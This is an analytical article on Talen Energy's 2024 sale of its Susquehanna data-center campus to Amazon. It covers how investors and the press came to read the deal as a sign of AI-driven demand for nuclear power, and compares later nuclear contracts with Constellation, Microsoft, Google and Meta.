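Talen recovered more than 75 MW of lost output at Susquehanna's second reactor during the spring 2025 outage and planned similar work on the first reactor for 2026, according to StatementDog's *Talen Energy Corp (TLN) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of the same investor call. Because the work restored lost output, it was not an uprate. Susquehanna produced more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although Talen had also planned a shorter outage.

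Most of Talen's growth since the contract has come from buying existing plants. Its fleet grew from 10,700 MW in June 2025 to 15,700 MW in August 2026, partly because it bought two large gas plants, Freedom and Guernsey. Its nuclear capacity stayed at 2,200 MW.

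## How investors and the press read the sale, and whether it signalled AI demand

Talen Energy reported that it bought back 225,000 shares for about $63 each in January 2024, two months before the sale. On April 1, four weeks after Talen announced the sale, its shares reached $98.99 and last traded at $94.80, according to MarketBeat (2024). By mid-2026 they cost about $378. Many people came to see the sale as a sign that AI was creating demand for firm carbon-free power, meaning power available around the clock from plants that burn no fossil fuel.

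### The first reaction

Only part of the early rise followed the sale. According to Good, the shares gained 20% between the announcement and the close on March 26. They closed near $94 that day, so they would have started near $79. MarketBeat's *Talen Energy (TLNE) Stock Price, News & Analysis* (2024) shows a low of $68 in the 50 days to April 29, so the price just before the sale was probably between $68 and $79.

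Talen had 59 million shares, so a gain of $15 to $26 a share added $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion to its market value. The $361 million in cash Talen kept from the sale accounts for about $6 a share. The rest equals roughly four to eight years of the $140 million in extra annual earnings Talen expected once Amazon reached 480 MW. That seems a sensible valuation for a long contract with a customer as creditworthy as Amazon, and investors did not have to believe in an AI boom to accept it.

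Talen's raised forecast for 2024 is even weaker evidence of AI demand. On March 14 the company told investors to expect adjusted earnings of $640 million to $840 million. The Amazon contracts contributed $15 million of the increase, or 2% of the forecast's midpoint. Most of the remaining increase came from the Nautilus bitcoin mine. Even after the increase, the midpoint was a third below Talen's 2023 earnings.

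Analysts on that day's call mostly asked about the bitcoin mine, the debt, the planned sale of the Texas plants and the next round of buybacks, according to the transcript in Intrinsic Alpha's *Talen Energy Corporation*. Only Ian Zaffino asked how else Talen could profit from data centers' need for power. Some analysts had thought the shares were undervalued before the sale. Oppenheimer set a price target of $77 in December, and Wolfe Research set one of $81 in February.

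The sale probably mattered more for how investors saw other nuclear owners. In a note quoted by Good, Morgan Stanley expected "ripple effects across the power generation and retail market landscape" from data centers' electricity needs, and pointed to Talen's deal. But the bank had already estimated on February 20, before the sale, that Vistra, which owns 6,500 MW of nuclear capacity, could earn another $131 million a year for each 1,000 MW it contracted to data centers.

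That comes to about $15 per MWh. Talen's projection for 2028 implies $33, but Talen measured its gain from the tax-credit floor, while Morgan Stanley may have started from a higher market price. Anyone who applied Talen's figure to Vistra's or Constellation's reactors would have expected very large profits.

When FERC rejected the larger direct supply in November 2024, shares of Talen, Constellation and Vistra all fell, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Talen, Constellation and Vistra tumble*. Constellation and Vistra had no stake in Susquehanna, so their investors had evidently been counting on similar deals.

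### From $63 to $378

| Date | Talen's share price | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about $63 | Buyback, before the sale |
| April 1, 2024 | $94.80 | Four weeks after the announcement |
| June 10, 2025 | about $255 | Eve of the second Amazon contract |
| June 11, 2025 | $272.92 | Announcement of that contract |
| Mid-2026 | $378.08 | Shortly before Talen's August results |

Benzinga reported that Talen's shares rose about 7% on the day of the 1,920 MW contract. They had already more than doubled since April 2024, a period in which FERC twice refused to let Talen supply more power directly to the campus. Amazon can't be the main reason for that earlier rise unless investors had guessed that a better contract was coming.

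Capacity prices are a more obvious cause. The increase from $49 to $270 per megawatt-day adds about $80,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity a plant sells. For Talen's 2,200 MW share of Susquehanna, that would be up to $177 million a year, more than the $140 million Talen had projected from Amazon for 2028. Talen's other PJM plants also gained.

AI demand may still have contributed to the rise in Talen's shares, because data centers helped push up capacity prices. PJM's December 2025 capacity auction ended at the price cap of $333.44, and the Market Monitor attributed most of the cost to forecast data-center growth, according to *Wiki/Physical layer*, an online compilation of power deals. If so, some of the rise in Talen's shares came from demand by data centers that buy nothing from the company.

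Buybacks also contributed to the rise in Talen's share price by dividing later gains among fewer shares. They don't create value by themselves, because the company pays cash for the shares. The number of Talen shares fell from 59 million at the end of 2023 to about 46 million in mid-2026. The share price rose sixfold from the January buyback, while the company's market value rose less than fivefold, from about $3.7 billion to $17.3 billion.

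In July 2024 Talen also moved its shares to the Nasdaq, where more investors could buy them. McFarland later told investors that Talen had enjoyed "strong tailwinds" since the Amazon contract and the listing, according to AllMind's *TLN Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, but he did not say how much each had contributed.

Investors did not insist on carbon-free power. In July 2025 Talen agreed to buy two gas plants, Freedom and Guernsey, for $3.5 billion, and the next day its shares jumped more than 23% to a record, as Menon and Kumar (2025) reported for Reuters in *Talen Energy shares soar to all-time high*. That was more than three times the reaction to the Amazon contract five weeks earlier. The brokerage UBS attributed the appeal to AI, because Talen would have more plants to offer as data centers' demand grew. Investors may also have thought that Talen got the plants at a good price.

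### How the story became one about AI

In March 2024, most coverage of the sale focused on things other than AI demand. Writing for the energy industry, Good stressed the price, the steady revenue and Talen's debts. On the technology site Slashdot, *Amazon Pays $650 Million For Nuclear-Powered Data Center* led with the direct nuclear supply. In the local Press Enterprise, Kendron (2024) reported that the site could become the country's largest data center run on "carbon-free power". Panettieri (2024), in *AWS Acquires Carbon-Free Data Center Campus From Talen Energy*, grouped the sale with the year's other sustainability deals.

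By August, CIO magazine was citing the purchase as evidence that AI companies "are going nuclear", according to Slashdot's *AI To Go Nuclear?*. The magazine wrote that more data centers at the site awaited approval from the "Nuclear Regulatory Agency", but the case then pending was before FERC. In October, Google and Amazon announced investments in small reactors within two days of each other, and *Silicon Valley is pouring billions into nuclear energy* (St. John and McDermott, 2024) described a general move by technology companies into nuclear energy. A month later, news reports treated FERC's refusal as a setback for nuclear-powered AI. FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, took a similar view in his dissent.

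Talen's written statements changed in much the same way. In its announcement of March 4, 2024, Talen praised "clean carbon-free power" and did not mention AI. It did not mention AI in the account of the sale in its results ten days later either. Talen did mention AI in its June 2025 release on the second contract, and its marketing page *Powering Data* now presents the Susquehanna arrangement as a way "to power AI safely and reliably".

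McFarland was already linking rising power demand to AI in March 2024. "AI and data centres are at the heart of that growth," he said, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*. He had an obvious interest in the idea, since it made Talen's plants look more valuable.

McFarland's figures did not isolate AI. One forecast he cited combined data centers, AI and cryptocurrency. In the World Nuclear News article, an extra 38,000 MW of US demand by 2028 appears to come from data centers and AI, but on the March 14 call he used the same number for growth from all causes, including new factories and electric vehicles.

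### What Amazon was buying

The campus's history is weak evidence against the view that the sale signalled AI demand. Talen had planned the site by 2021, and its first customer mined bitcoin, so AI was clearly not the main reason for building it. But we can infer little from that about why Amazon wanted it three years later.

Amazon's climate policy is a better objection to reading the sale as a sign of AI demand. In 2019 the company promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, and it would have wanted carbon-free power for ordinary cloud computing too. It also paid separately for carbon-free energy that Susquehanna sold to the grid. Those payments supplied no electricity to Amazon's servers, so they can be explained by a climate target but not by a need to run AI.

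The original schedule also looks cautious for a company desperate for power. Amazon committed to adding 120 MW a year and kept the right to stop at 480 MW. An ordinary cloud business with a climate target could plausibly have signed that contract.

The 2025 contract fits the AI reading much better. Amazon doubled the maximum amount of power it could buy, gave up the right to stop halfway, accepted grid charges, and described its $20 billion of construction in Pennsylvania as AI infrastructure. This is good evidence of what Amazon wanted in 2025, but weaker evidence of what it wanted in March 2024, because its plans could have changed a lot in fifteen months. The fairest reading of the original sale is that Amazon bought room to grow, with AI as one likely use.

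The "carbon-free" part of the claim is less certain than the "firm" part. On the same March 14 call, two weeks after selling nuclear power to Amazon, McFarland said that data-center developers were looking at gas and that it was "not that far fetched" that some were considering coal. If he was right, many developers wanted reliable power soon, from whatever plant could supply it. Buyers with climate targets would pay more for nuclear power, but they were only part of the market.

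Companies outside the technology industry also buy nuclear power. In June 2026 Walmart agreed to buy 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant in Illinois, mainly for a distribution center, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*.

### Old output and new output

Later nuclear contracts show that technology companies' interest was not a one-off. They differ a good deal in how much electricity they add.

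A new data center that buys power from an operating reactor adds demand but no supply, which is why the Market Monitor warned about prices and emissions. If it instead pays for upgrades that add as much power as it uses, the new supply covers the new demand. A contract can also preserve output by keeping open a plant that would otherwise have closed.

| Contract | Volume | New output | Delivery |
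|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Talen, 2025 | up to 1,920 MW | None committed | Over the grid |
| Microsoft and Constellation, 2024 | about 835 MW | About 835 MW, from a closed reactor | Over the grid |
| Amazon and Constellation, 2026 | 690 MW | 190 MW | Over the grid |
| Google and Constellation, 2026 | 3,590 MW in two contracts | 890 MW | Over the grid |

Microsoft's contract adds the most generation relative to its size, because the reactor behind it would otherwise produce nothing. Constellation agreed to restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which it had shut down for economic reasons, and to sell Microsoft the power for 20 years.

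Amazon's contract at Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, is more mixed. The headline of Constellation's announcement (2026) gives the 190 MW that the company will add, but the contract covers 690 MW, as World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026) explains. The other 500 MW matches no new output. Constellation expects to add the 190 MW between 2030 and 2032 and credits Amazon with making that possible. But it had outlined the same upgrade in November 2025, almost a year before announcing the contract, so Amazon's money may have mattered less than Constellation suggests.

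The Calvert Cliffs contract could have a larger effect by keeping the plant open. The plant's licenses expire in 2034 and 2036, and Constellation says the guaranteed revenue will help it renew them for 20 years. Susquehanna needed less help because its costs were low and its licenses expire later.

Google's agreement is the largest. Constellation will upgrade 11 reactors at six plants, adding 890 MW before the end of 2032, with the first upgrade due by 2028. Google will support the upgrades by buying power for 20 years. It also signed a 15-year contract for 2,700 MW from Constellation's PJM fleet, which preserves income for existing plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). New output is therefore about a quarter of the total, similar to the share in Amazon's deal at Calvert Cliffs.

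Constellation expects to invest more than $4.3 billion in the upgrades, or about $4.8 million per megawatt. A customer willing to support that much construction is better evidence of lasting demand than one that contracts for power already on the market. Google's energy chief also said the company's data-center growth drove the deal (Peterson Corio, 2026, *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*), but that growth covers all of Google's computing, of which AI is only a part.

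*Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Google and Calvert Cliffs contracts together support almost 1,100 MW of expansion. Many other contracts add much less. Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 1,121 MW from the Clinton plant in Illinois, where upgrades would add 30 MW, according to Constellation (2025). That contract starts in 2027, when a state subsidy for the plant ends, so it is partly meant to replace the subsidy.

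None of the three Constellation contracts in the table includes the direct connection that made the 2024 sale famous. If the other companies copied anything from Talen's deal, it was the long contract at a good price.

### Montour

Talen wanted to repeat its Susquehanna success at Montour, a 1,504 MW gas plant in Pennsylvania, so it asked Montour County to rezone nearby farmland for data centers. Good (2026) reported that all three county commissioners voted no on February 10, 2026, because of concerns about affordability and the environment.

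Getting approval had been much easier in Salem Township, which changed its zoning within three months of the sale to Amazon, though the campus there already had substations and a finished shell. At Montour, Talen was looking for a data-center customer and had the power plant to supply one, but it could not get permission to use the land.

McFarland said Talen would respond to the vote as it had to FERC's refusal, by finding another way to do the business. The company still planned to sign a contract for 1,000 MW, with delivery from 2028. Analysts at Scotiabank thought that, apart from Susquehanna, few of Talen's older plants ran steadily enough to suit data centers. They thought its newly acquired gas plants should attract large cloud companies. Because power can be delivered over the grid, the data center need not be next to the plant, and Talen can look for a county more willing to approve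 it.
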